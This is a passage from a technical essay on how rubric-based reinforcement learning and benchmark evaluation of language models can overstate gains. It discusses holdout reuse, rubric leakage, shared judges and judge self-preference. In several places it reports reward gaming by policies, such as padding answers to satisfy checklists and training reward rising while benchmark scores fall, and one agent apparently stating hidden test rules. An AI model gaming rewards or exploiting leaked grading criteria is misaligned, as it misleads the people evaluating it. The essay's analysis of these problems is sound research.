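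A score between 0 and 1 can rise by a step of 0.05 only about 20 times. This limits how many different histories of published scores a team could see, however it reacts, and the proof adds up the risk of error over all of them. The error in the published best score is therefore at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can do better than $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ in general. Hardt later narrowed the gap between these two bounds by adding noise to the Ladder, which reduced the error to about $n^{-2/5}$. He also demonstrated an attack that misleads the original version but not the noisy one.

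With 20 versions and 1,000 prompts, the Ladder's error bound is about 21 points, ignoring constants, which is too large to judge a 2-point gain. The theory is more helpful for identifying dangerous habits than for calculating error bars.

A practical version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, requiring an improvement of at least $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the current best. This corresponds to a significance test at a level of roughly 0.15. In the example with errors correlated at 0.8, a new rubric would have to beat the current best by 0.6 points to count as an improvement. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test mainly heuristic, because a submission written in response to earlier scores may depend on the hidden data, and because they don't correct for applying the test many times. This version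 of the Ladder nevertheless showed only a small bias under their attack. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, it gave nearly the same ranking as the site's own leaderboard.

Both algorithms protect only the estimate of how a policy would score on more prompts from the same source, with the same judge and criteria. In the previous section's invented example, they address the one point lost on fresh prompts but not the eight lost afterwards. They also don't correct for a lucky training run. Their guarantees hold only if the team sees nothing of the hidden set except the algorithm's answers.

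### Why old test sets held up, and whether rubrics will be as lucky

Researchers found that reusing test sets had done surprisingly little harm in practice. By 2018, the field had been tuning image classifiers on the same test sets for years. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets that followed the original collection procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy on the new sets fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% for ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*.

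The usual explanation for those drops is that the new images differed slightly from the old ones, and two findings suggest that overfitting was not the cause. If researchers had overfit to the old test sets, each further gain on them should have brought a smaller gain on the new ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* found no such diminishing returns on either benchmark. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) adds that accuracy fell by a comparable amount for models older than ImageNet itself, which nobody could have tuned to it.

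Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner test because the organisers set aside fresh data from the same source. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* reports that a study of about a hundred competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were "deeply surprised" by such results, having thought it reasonable to ask whether reusing the same benchmarks in thousands of papers might lead to overfitting.

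There are several possible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect running the Ladder by hand. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, that the scores of models which make the same mistakes differ less by chance. This is the effect seen above, where a correlation of 0.8 more than halved the selection bias. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) suggests that having many possible labels reduces overfitting, which would help less on a benchmark made of yes-or-no criteria. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* had little evidence for choosing between model similarity and Ladder-like behaviour, and cautions that its experiments do not rule out every form of adaptive overfitting.

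Part of this good news should carry over to rubrics, because successive versions of a rubric usually share most of their criteria, and policies trained from the same starting model share many errors. But ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, and a test of 1,000 prompts has about seven times the sampling noise for the same spread of scores. A team that cares about differences of one or two points is looking for effects close in size to that noise.

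The bigger difference is that a rubric author can read the conversations in which the policy failed, while the designer of an image classifier mostly learns from a test set through a score. The rubric author can see that the policy didn't ask about pregnancy or gave a dose in the wrong units, and write a criterion for each failure. Dwork and colleagues prove that if everything the analyst has learned from the data fits into $b$ bits, the probability of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most $2^b$. For one policy fixed in advance and 1,000 prompts, the probability of overstating the true score by 5 points is at most 0.7%. One sentence in a rubric can contain far more than eight bits, and eight bits are enough to multiply that bound by 256, which takes it above 100% and makes it useless.

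That is a worst case. A criterion about asking for pregnancy status will probably help with other patients too, like the criterion for emergencies in the previous section. A rubric also affects the policy only through training, so even a criterion written for one test conversation changes nothing unless the policy can satisfy or violate it on some training prompt. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are therefore somewhat reassuring for a team that sees only scores, but less so for a team that reads the failures. I would not apply them to the second team without a direct test.

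### Keeping the failures apart from the final test

Current systems for revising rubrics and prompts automatically deal with this by letting the model that writes the revisions read some cases and hiding others from it. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, do so for rubrics that grade how well an AI agent uses "skills", which are written procedures for recurring jobs such as filling in a court form. In each round, the current rubric grades ten recorded runs of the agent, and a language model reads the results and proposes a small edit. The system then compares the old and new rubrics on hidden runs, normally five. It accepts the edit only if all of these hold:

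- The new rubric does no worse on a set of hard checks, such as refusing credit for steps that the record does not support.
- Its quality score, which covers such things as evidence and compactness, rises by more than 0.2.
- The improvement includes something more substantial than a more confident judge.
- The edit leaves the key steps, the weights and the external pass-or-fail check alone.

The required margin resembles the Ladder's step. But the same five runs are used to judge versions in every round, for up to six rounds, and then to choose the final version from those accepted. The winner's quality score on those runs is therefore a biased estimate, and with only five runs, chance can change the score considerably.

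Zhu and colleagues do keep separate evidence for the final comparison. Two annotators wrote reference rubrics for 50 task instances from ten task families, and the researchers used these only for evaluation. The revised rubrics covered 83.7% of the key points in these references, up from 71.6% for the initial rubrics. However, the selection apparently did use the test tasks themselves. The system revised rubrics for 28 tasks, which matches the 18 training families plus the ten test families, so the agent's runs on the test families probably shaped those families' rubrics.

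The researchers also fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on runs selected using the rubrics. Replacing the initial rubrics with the revised ones raised the share of test tasks solved from 16% to 24% for the smaller model and from 28% to 32% for the larger. A separate program checked whether each task was solved, so the rubrics were not used in scoring. But the test had 50 tasks, so the smaller model solved four more and the larger two more, and the researchers did only one training run per setting.

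Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, use three sets of tasks instead of two. They optimise the prompts of a research agent built on GPT-5.4, so their study involves neither rubric revision nor policy training, but the selection problem is the same. A second model reads the agent's work on 24 training tasks, along with comments from the judges, and rewrites the prompts. The search picks the best of its candidates on 24 validation tasks. Another 500 tasks serve only for reporting, and no news article supplies questions to more than one of the three sets. The researchers ran the whole search three times:

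| Run | Gain on the 24 validation tasks | Gain on the 500 untouched tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

On average, the gain on untouched data was half the gain on validation data. A team that had stopped after the first run and reported the validation score would have overstated its gain by a factor of 2.6. The gain on untouched data also ranged from 0.079 to 0.130 across runs that differed only in their seed.

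Memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap, although nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. The gain on those 24 questions was only 0.090, about the same as on the untouched tasks, and the answers could hardly have helped on the validation tasks, which came from other articles. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small, noisy set, and a rough calculation is consistent with that. Rewards vary from task to task with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of 0.06. If the errors were independent, picking the best of seven equally good prompts, the number of candidates in the first run, would inflate the winner's score by about 0.08. The gap in that run was 0.123.

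Their most useful result for rubric authors comes from varying the feedback given to the model that rewrites the prompts. When that model received the judges' comments on each aspect of an answer, the score on 120 held-out tasks rose by 0.075. When it received only a single number, the held-out score fell by 0.021, even though the validation score rose by 0.040. The evidence is thin, with two runs per setting, and the single-number runs either accepted no change or improved on validation while getting worse on the held-out tasks. Still, it suggests that designers find changes that generalise by reading about failures, and that hiding everything but the score could make generalisation worse. Designers can read failures as long as they come from prompts that play no part in the reported result. The reserved set stops being independent once someone uses its score to choose the next version.

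The 500 held-out tasks had no topics in common with the development tasks, but they were scored with the same reward and judges. Lumer and colleagues rescored only 12 of them with a judge from another company. The gain was 0.129, against 0.069 with the original judges. This is encouraging, but 12 tasks are far too few to settle how much of the gain depends on the choice of judge.

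## When training and test share prompts, criteria or judges

Lumer and colleagues used the same judges in development and the final test, but different topics. Rubric studies often use the same prompts and criteria in training and testing too, and each kind of overlap needs its own check.

### Overlap in the text of prompts and criteria

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 2,000 medical consultations from outside HealthBench. The model's score on HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, rose from 7.0 to 27.5 out of 100.

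The prompts were new, but the criteria were modeled on HealthBench's. For each new consultation, the system looked up similar cases and their criteria among the other 4,000 or so HealthBench conversations, and a language model wrote a rubric using these as examples.

Wang and colleagues checked the library for leaked test items by comparing each item with its nearest neighbours in HealthBench-Hard. They compared prompts and rubrics separately, using a similarity score based on sequences of three to five characters. The score gives rare sequences more weight and equals 1 for identical texts. They counted an item as a leak only if its prompt similarity was at least 0.90 and its rubric similarity was at least 0.80. Very few items met both thresholds.

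The joint condition detects test conversations copied along with their rubrics, but it misses a copied rubric attached to a new conversation. High rubric similarity on its own was common, which Wang and colleagues attribute to templates that recur throughout HealthBench. They conclude that their results show "generalization to unseen prompts within a common rubric framework", not robustness to completely new rubrics. Of the layers described earlier, they changed the prompts but not who wrote the criteria. The test also examined the library, not the rubrics that trained the policy, and character matching will miss a paraphrase such as "call an ambulance" for "contact emergency services".

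Another experiment in the paper indicates how much the library mattered. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the test judge, the untrained policy scored 7.2. Training raised this to 10.7 with rubrics that one model wrote without the library, and to 17.9 with library-based rubrics, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the library. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the library making rubrics more specific to each case, since near-duplicates fell from 1.29% of rubric pairs to 0.08%. That is plausible, but examples from HealthBench also show the rubric writer which behaviour HealthBench rewards. A library of the same size from an unrelated medical benchmark would help separate the two effects, because it would keep the specificity without the resemblance to HealthBench.

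The gains were also uneven. In the main experiment, the policy's completeness score rose from 0.8 to 38.1 and its accuracy score from 24.1 to 31.8, while its communication quality score fell from 57.5 to 45.3. This pattern would appear if the policy had learned to cover more checklist items at the expense of readability, but also if it had learned to ask patients the questions it used to skip.

### Criteria that the question gives away

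A question can also overlap with its own grading criteria. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined existing datasets that turn research papers into planning exercises, in which a model reads a research question and proposes methods and experiments. In these datasets, 11.90% to 34.10% of the criteria could be inferred from the question alone. If all criteria carry equal weight, a policy might collect up to a third of the reward by restating the question at length. This would also raise its score on any benchmark built the same way, and a search for copied training items would not detect the problem.

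Their remedy takes the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. A language model proposes ten criteria from the question alone and ten more with access to the reference answer. The system merges the two lists, ranks the criteria by importance and keeps ten. The share of criteria that the question reveals falls to 3.7%.

A lower rate is not always better. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test question about the prevalence, clinical features and treatment outcomes of childhood tuberculosis in Nigeria. Three of the six criteria it lists for the question each require the answer to cover one of these topics. Anyone could guess these criteria from the question, but they are reasonable, and one of the trained models failed the one on treatment outcomes. Such criteria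 do harm when a judge gives credit for merely restating the question. Designers can easily test for this by having the judge score a response that does only that.

### Rubric writers that may remember the benchmark

Language models now write many training rubrics, and some models have memorised benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other test items that were not in the input. One model reproduced a programming problem, including a typo in the original.

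An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched. By that standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming test HumanEval and 34.6% of the main GPQA set, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of the GPQA set. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items without having seen them.

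A second experiment is closer to rubrics because it concerns hidden grading rules. It replicated an earlier report on Terminal-Bench, where an AI agent carries out computer tasks that hidden tests check. While working, Kimi-K3.1-Pro appeared to state hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. For a harmonisation exercise in the style of Bach, it listed all four vocal ranges that the tests checked but the instructions omitted. However, textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, so a well-informed model might guess them, which weakens this example.

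None of these 20 benchmarks uses rubrics, and nobody in the study asked a model to write one, so the risk to rubric training is inferred. HealthBench's criteria have been public since 2025, and models trained after that may have been trained on them. A designer who asked such a model for a rubric about haemophilia could receive HealthBench's own criteria without having opened the benchmark.

Memorisation of the benchmark distorts a rubric comparison more when the rubric writer has done it than when the policy has. If the old and new policies start from the same base model, any answers it has memorised should raise both scores, so most of the effect cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. But a memorised criterion in the new rubric affects only the new policy. The team can reduce this risk by using a rubric writer whose training data end before the benchmark's publication. It can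 also test for memorisation by showing the writer half of a test conversation's criteria and checking whether it supplies the rest in the original wording.

### Changing only the source of the rubric

If resemblance to a benchmark were the main reason scores rose, the benchmark's own rubrics should train the best policy. Mei and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model they had first fine-tuned to use a search tool. They trained it on 1,000 prompts, keeping the training method the same and varying the source of the rubrics. For the GPT-5 and Gemini rubrics, a research agent searched for relevant facts and common mistakes, which the respective model then turned into criteria.

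| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| The training datasets themselves | 73.2 | 42.6 | 37.1 | 54.3 | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 80.3 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 57.3 | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| The policy itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 36.4 | 55.8 | 78.0 | 85.3 |

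Training with the datasets' own rubrics, which the paper calls benchmark-native, did not produce the outright best score on any of the six tests, partly because only one of those tests, ResearchQA, was also a source of the rubrics. ResearchQA scores answers to research questions by how many of its criteria they meet, and it supplied 300 of the 1,000 training prompts. HealthBench supplied 200, but Mei and colleagues did not report a HealthBench score. The remaining 500 came from two science and medicine datasets and a set of writing tasks. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMLU are multiple-choice tests with no rubrics of their own.

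On ResearchQA itself, the policy trained with the native rubrics came within half a point of the one trained with GPT-5's, a gap too small to interpret. When Mei and colleagues scored a single model on 100, 400 and 800 questions, it got 70.4, 72.6 and 71.5. Using the same questions for every policy removes some of this noise, but not the variation between training runs.

A rubric that matches the benchmark's may also train a model poorly for a more general reason. A criterion has no effect on a GRPO update when every response in a group gets the same verdict on it, and Mei and colleagues used groups of only four. If the policy meets a criterion 90% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups. If it meets the criterion 98% of the time, this happens in about 92%. Benchmark designers choose criteria to grade finished models, and there is no reason to expect those criteria to also distinguish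 four attempts by one small model.

Mei and colleagues suggest that native rubrics can be too coarse, cover too little or set their criteria at the wrong level of detail. The native rubrics in this study averaged 8.9 criteria of 27 words each. GPT-5's averaged 24.4 criteria of 5 words each, though the paper elsewhere gives the average as 11.4 criteria. On a question about COVID-19 in people with cystic fibrosis, policies trained on the two sets of rubrics ran nearly identical searches, but the one trained on GPT-5's scored 0.875 and the other 0.500. The higher-scoring answer listed individual drugs and lung-function thresholds, which the other answer, though relevant, left out.

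A direct test of rubric size gives this explanation only mixed support. Mei and colleagues had the policy write rubrics of four sizes and trained a new policy with each. The ResearchQA scores were 70.2, 62.2, 70.3 and 71.9, from the smallest rubrics to the largest. The second score is 8 points below the first, a bigger difference than any between rubric sources on that benchmark, although the paper describes the research benchmarks as improving steadily with size.

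GPT-5's rubrics beat the benchmark's own, but that doesn't show that they reflect genuine quality, because a policy that learns to list facts can gain on any checklist. A rubric's distance from a benchmark doesn't make it good either. In a stress test with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the policy kept writing its own rubrics for further rounds. Between the third and fourth rounds, its average training reward rose from 0.50 to 0.66, while its average on the three research benchmarks fell from 51.1 to 22.7.

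### The same judge in training and testing

A shared judge should be the easiest overlap to remove, since another model can regrade the same responses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a similar test in *Autorubric*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complicated instructions, using expert-written criteria and Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. When the original and trained models wrote new responses and GPT-5.4-mini graded them, the gain was 0.023.

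The missing 0.016 could be judge coupling, the part of a gain that is specific to the training judge, but Rao and Callison-Burch call the check inconclusive because the responses changed along with the judge. They had also picked the trained model as the best of ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts, so the 0.039 includes some luck, part of which would disappear with new responses whichever judge graded them. If the ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula would put the selection bias at about 0.018, slightly more than the missing 0.016.

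The sample is also small. The paper's effect sizes imply standard errors of about 0.017 for the first gain and 0.020 for the second. If the errors are independent, the gap of 0.016 between the two gains has a standard error of 0.026. The data are therefore compatible both with no judge coupling and with coupling that accounts for the whole gain.

A cleaner check would be to save one set of responses from each model, on prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, and have both judges grade every response. This would require more prompts. Detecting a gap of 0.016 four times out of five would take about 690 if the judges' disagreement about the gain had a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts.

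The same paper shows a larger gap in an experiment that revised written instructions instead of training a policy. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed ten scientific papers. Gemini-3-Flash graded the reviews against a rubric, and a language model then rewrote the instructions based on which criteria the reviews had failed.

| Instructions for the reviewer | Gemini-3-Flash's score | GPT-5.4-mini's score |
|---|---|---|
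| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Revised after Gemini-3-Flash's feedback | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Written by experts | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The gain from revision falls from 0.38 under the judge whose feedback shaped the revised instructions to 0.16 under the other judge. The revised instructions also score above the experts' version with the first judge and below it with the second. GPT-5.4-mini again graded freshly written reviews, and with ten papers the order of these two versions could easily be chance, but the drop in the gain is large enough to take seriously.

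The training judge also affects what the policy learns, whichever judge grades it afterwards. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same rubrics and five different judges. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, up from 0.257 before this training. On half of GPQA-Diamond, accuracy ranged from 0.345 to 0.406, averaged over five training runs per judge. GPQA is multiple choice, so these differences can't come from a training judge sharing a test judge's biases. They suggest that some judges gave more useful rewards than others.

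Changing the judge alone produced a 4.3-point spread on HealthBench, about four times the 1.1 points that separated physicians' rubrics from synthetic ones in *Rubrics as Rewards*. This makes it hard to compare rubrics across papers that use different judges. Likewise, a team that changes its rubric and judge together cannot credit the rubric with the result.

GPT-4o-mini was one of the five training judges and also graded the HealthBench test, but the evidence conflicts on whether matching judges gave an advantage. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens (word pieces), the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.296, below those trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.317) and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (0.310). On the full English set, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the Gemini-trained policy scored 0.296. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini apparently scored above 0.330,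 since Liu and colleagues report that score for a combination of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek and describe it as slightly worse than the individual judges.

Answer length may explain part of the reversal. In the shorter test, 43% of the GPT-4o-mini policy's answers reached 4,000 characters, roughly the limit, compared with 16% of the Gemini policy's. When Liu and colleagues penalised length in training, the GPT-4o-mini policy's answers shrank by more than half and its score rose to 0.314.

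*InfiMed-ORBIT* includes a similar comparison, with GPT-OSS-120B as the fixed test judge. Training with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, gave a HealthBench-Hard score of 17.2, and training with Qwen3-30B-A3B gave 17.9. Wang and colleagues take the results as evidence against overfitting to one evaluator. The family match brought no visible benefit, although two policies are too few to rule out a small one.

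### Judges that favour their own family

Changing the judge may not help much if the new judge has the same preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured whether judges favour answers from their own model family, using 194 prompts and four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements.

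A judge may support its own family's answers more often than other families' answers because it is biased or because those answers are better. The gap is 16.0 points for the Qwen judge and almost zero for the Yi judge. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest, so even fair judges would produce a difference like this.

Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared judges. Counting ties as half, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three judges. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the other three. Both win rates were about 7.6 points higher with the family's own judge. Across the four model families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7.

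The algebra shows why the direction of comparison matters. The support that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $c$ is

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ the judge's general generosity, $b_c$ the strength of the answers and $\gamma_{jc}$ whatever is particular to that pairing. The generosity term is zero here, because each judgement divides exactly one point between two answers. The $\gamma$ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each family, so if the same-family term is $\gamma_{ff}$, the other three average $-\gamma_{ff}/3$. Comparing families under one judge gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes strength with favouritism. Comparing judges on one family's answers gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and the strength term disappears.

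The preference persisted when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human graders' verdicts. Familiarity seems to explain much of it. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. The study involved no training, but its result suggests how judge coupling could survive a change of judge. Training might push a policy toward text that the training judge finds familiar, and a test judge from the same family could reward that familiarity too.

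When the same judge grades two policies trained from the same starting model with different rubrics, most of the judge's preference for its own model family should raise both scores equally and cancel out when they are compared. It does not cancel out when a paper compares its policy with other companies' models. In *PaperGym*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the training criteria, graded every test answer and was also one of the models tested. It scored 79.59 on ResearchQA, the highest of all the models. It may have been the best model, but the score is weak evidence of that because it graded its own answers.

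### Crossing two rubrics with two benchmarks

The comparison Awuni and colleagues made with judges also works for rubrics. Suppose emergency physicians (source A) and family doctors (source B) each write a set of training rubrics and a separate benchmark. A team trains one policy with each set of rubrics, using the same starting model, training prompts, judge and length of training. It then measures each policy's gain over the starting model on both benchmarks. The numbers are invented.

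| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics from source A | +12 | +5 |
| Rubrics from source B | +6 | +9 |

The average gain is 10.5 points when the rubric and benchmark have the same source and 5.5 points when they have different sources, a same-source advantage of 5 points.

The comparison needs all four cells. For the policy trained with source A's rubrics alone, the advantage would be 12 − 5 = 7, but this includes the 2 points by which gains on benchmark A generally exceed those on benchmark B. For benchmark A alone, it would be 12 − 6 = 6, which includes the 1 point by which source A's rubrics are generally better. Averaging over both sources removes these differences.

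Two very different situations could produce the same table, so we can't assume that the 5 points are benchmark tuning and the 5.5 points are genuine improvement. The figures below divide up the average same-source gain.

| Part of the gain | If all of it is genuine | If all of it is tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Better care that both benchmarks test | 5.5 | 0 |
| Better care that only the rubric's own benchmark tests | 5 | 0 |
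| Habits that both benchmarks wrongly reward | 0 | 5.5 |
| Habits that only the rubric's own benchmark wrongly rewards | 0 | 5 |

In the first situation, emergency physicians wrote rubrics that improve emergency care, and their benchmark tests more emergency care. The family doctors did the same for long-term illness. The same-source advantage comes from real expertise, and the cross-source gain understates what each rubric achieved. In the second situation, both policies learned to pad their answers, which both benchmarks reward, and each also learned the phrases its own source favours. The padding raises the cross-source gain without improving care, as would an error common to all judges.

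The design measures how much a gain depends on who wrote the test. If a hospital plans to use a third checklist by other authors, 5.5 points is a more sensible forecast than 10.5. An advantage near zero would make heavy tuning to one source's wording unlikely, though shared habits could still account for the gain.

Mei and colleagues' results allow half of this calculation, since ResearchQA shares a source with some of the native rubrics and DeepResearchBench, which compares reports with expert-written references, does not. The native rubrics scored 0.5 points below GPT-5's on ResearchQA and 0.4 below on DeepResearchBench. They scored 1.5 points above Gemini's on ResearchQA and 1.1 above on DeepResearchBench. Sharing a source with the benchmark therefore changed the native rubrics' relative score by −0.1 points in one comparison and +0.4 in the other, which is effectively nothing. However,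 only 30% of the training prompts came from ResearchQA, and the study had no rubrics native to DeepResearchBench, which the other half of the calculation requires.

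## Testing the rubric itself, without training a model

In the comparisons so far, a rubric is judged by the policy it trains, so the starting model, the training settings and random variation between runs all affect the result. A rubric can also be tested directly, without a policy, by checking how it scores a given set of responses.

A direct test of a rubric doesn't use the policy's benchmark score, so it can support or contradict that score. Suppose a revised rubric raises a policy's HealthBench score by 5 points. The gain is easier to believe if the new rubric also separates correct prescriptions from dangerous ones better than the old one did. If only its agreement with HealthBench's own criteria has improved, tuning toward the benchmark is the more likely explanation. Direct tests may not predict the results of training, but they can show what a rubric rewards before a policy starts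 to exploit it.

### Agreement with people's choices

The simplest measure is preference accuracy, the share of response pairs in which a judge using the rubric picks the response that people preferred. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,147 such pairs from public datasets, keeping those that were hard for at least one of three reasons: the instruction had many requirements, the reasoning contained hidden mistakes, or the worse response looked better because it was longer, tidier or more confident.

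For each instruction, two annotators then each wrote a rubric without seeing either response, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions, usually into four to six yes-or-no criteria. Hiding the responses matters because annotators who have seen the winning one can write criteria that simply describe it.

Each judge compared the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. These are four of the seven judges:

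| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were more accurate with human rubrics than with self-written ones, by 22 to 28 points. Guessing would get 50%, and some judges do worse than that because the worse response looks better in so many of the pairs. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

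Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Adding more human criteria did help, raising Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight. Even with human rubrics, accuracy levels off at about 85%, partly because judges sometimes correctly mark a response as failing an essential criterion and choose it anyway.

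Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five ways of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. They call this unmatched share a hallucination rate, which seems harsh, because some of the unmatched criteria could be sensible. A 15-item rubric with exactly one match for each item in a five-item human rubric would still have 67% of its items unmatched.

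The criteria that generated rubrics leave out are more worrying. In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries for the MongoDB database and handles "all the cases". The human rubric requires the response to admit that this is unrealistic. The generated rubric instead requires particular software libraries and a complete solution, so the judge scores a partial converter presented as handling everything higher than a response that states its limits.

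### Agreement with experts' rubrics

Comparing two responses yields only one choice, but an expert's rubric can rank many responses to the same task. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) used such rankings to test a method that drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's responses from a weak model's. The method then adds missing requirements to that rubric and removes misleading criteria.

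For each test task, eight other models wrote one response each. GPT-5 mini graded the eight responses against the generated rubric and against the experts' rubric, and the researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the distance between response $i$'s positions in the two rankings, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{84}\quad\text{for } n=8$$

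Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Rubricon averaged 0.428 over four benchmarks, and the next-best method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, averaged 0.393. Tkachenko and colleagues describe this as a 9% relative improvement. At a correlation of 0.428, a typical response is about 2.45 places from its position in the experts' ranking (root mean square), compared with 2.52 for the next-best method and 3.24 for a random order. Two panels of experts would also disagree with each other somewhat, so 1 is not a realistic target.

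On HealthBench, one of the four benchmarks, the experts' rubric is the benchmark's own, so a rubric copied from HealthBench would correlate with it almost perfectly. A high correlation with the reported benchmark's criteria is therefore poor evidence against tuning, because tuning would produce it too. The case for Rubricon is stronger because it also came first on the other three benchmarks, which cover professional and consumer tasks.

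Rubricon and two of its rivals saw example responses and, on some benchmarks, expert-written material, while two trained rubric generators saw only the prompt. To check how much this difference mattered, Tkachenko and colleagues gave one of those generators, QSRG, the extra context, and its correlation on HealthBench rose from 0.172 to 0.279. That gain of 0.107 is more than four times the gap between Rubricon (0.388) and Recursive Rubric Decomposition (0.365) on the same benchmark.

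Rubricon's rubrics scored the preferred response higher 59.8% of the time on pairs from RubricBench, half a percentage point more than the runner-up, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. This figure excludes pairs whose two scores differed by 0.10 or less, so it is not comparable with the accuracies in the table above. The excluded pairs also depend on the rubric being tested, so the methods may have been evaluated on different pairs.

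### Editing an answer to satisfy one rubric

Two rubrics can rank models similarly even if they reward different things. For example, the earlier rubric that rewards citing guidelines could match a physician's ranking only because better-informed models cite more.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* by deliberately changing an answer. They used 105 HealthBench questions, with rubrics generated by three models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus 5).

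1. GPT-5.6-Terra answers the question, and Gemini 3.8 Flash grades the answer against the physicians' rubric and a generated one.
2. GPT-5.6-Terra edits its answer as little as possible so that it passes every criterion in one of the two rubrics. In a separate run, it edits the answer to fail every criterion.
3. Gemini grades the edited answer against the other rubric.

For edits that aim to pass, the measure of transfer is

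$$Q^{+} = \frac{\text{criteria passed after the edit} - \text{criteria passed before}}{\text{criteria failed before}}$$

with all the counts taken on the other rubric. If an answer met six of the physicians' ten criteria before the edit and seven after it, $Q^+$ is 1/4. The measure for edits that aim to fail swaps "passed" and "failed".

| Edit | Effect on the other rubric | Length after the edit |
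|---|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Physicians' rubric gains 11% with Opus 5's rubrics, and no significant amount with the other two | 146% |
| Pass every physicians' criterion | Generated rubric gains a significant amount only for Qwen3.8-27B | 123% |
| Fail every physicians' criterion | Generated rubric loses 40–65% | 62% |
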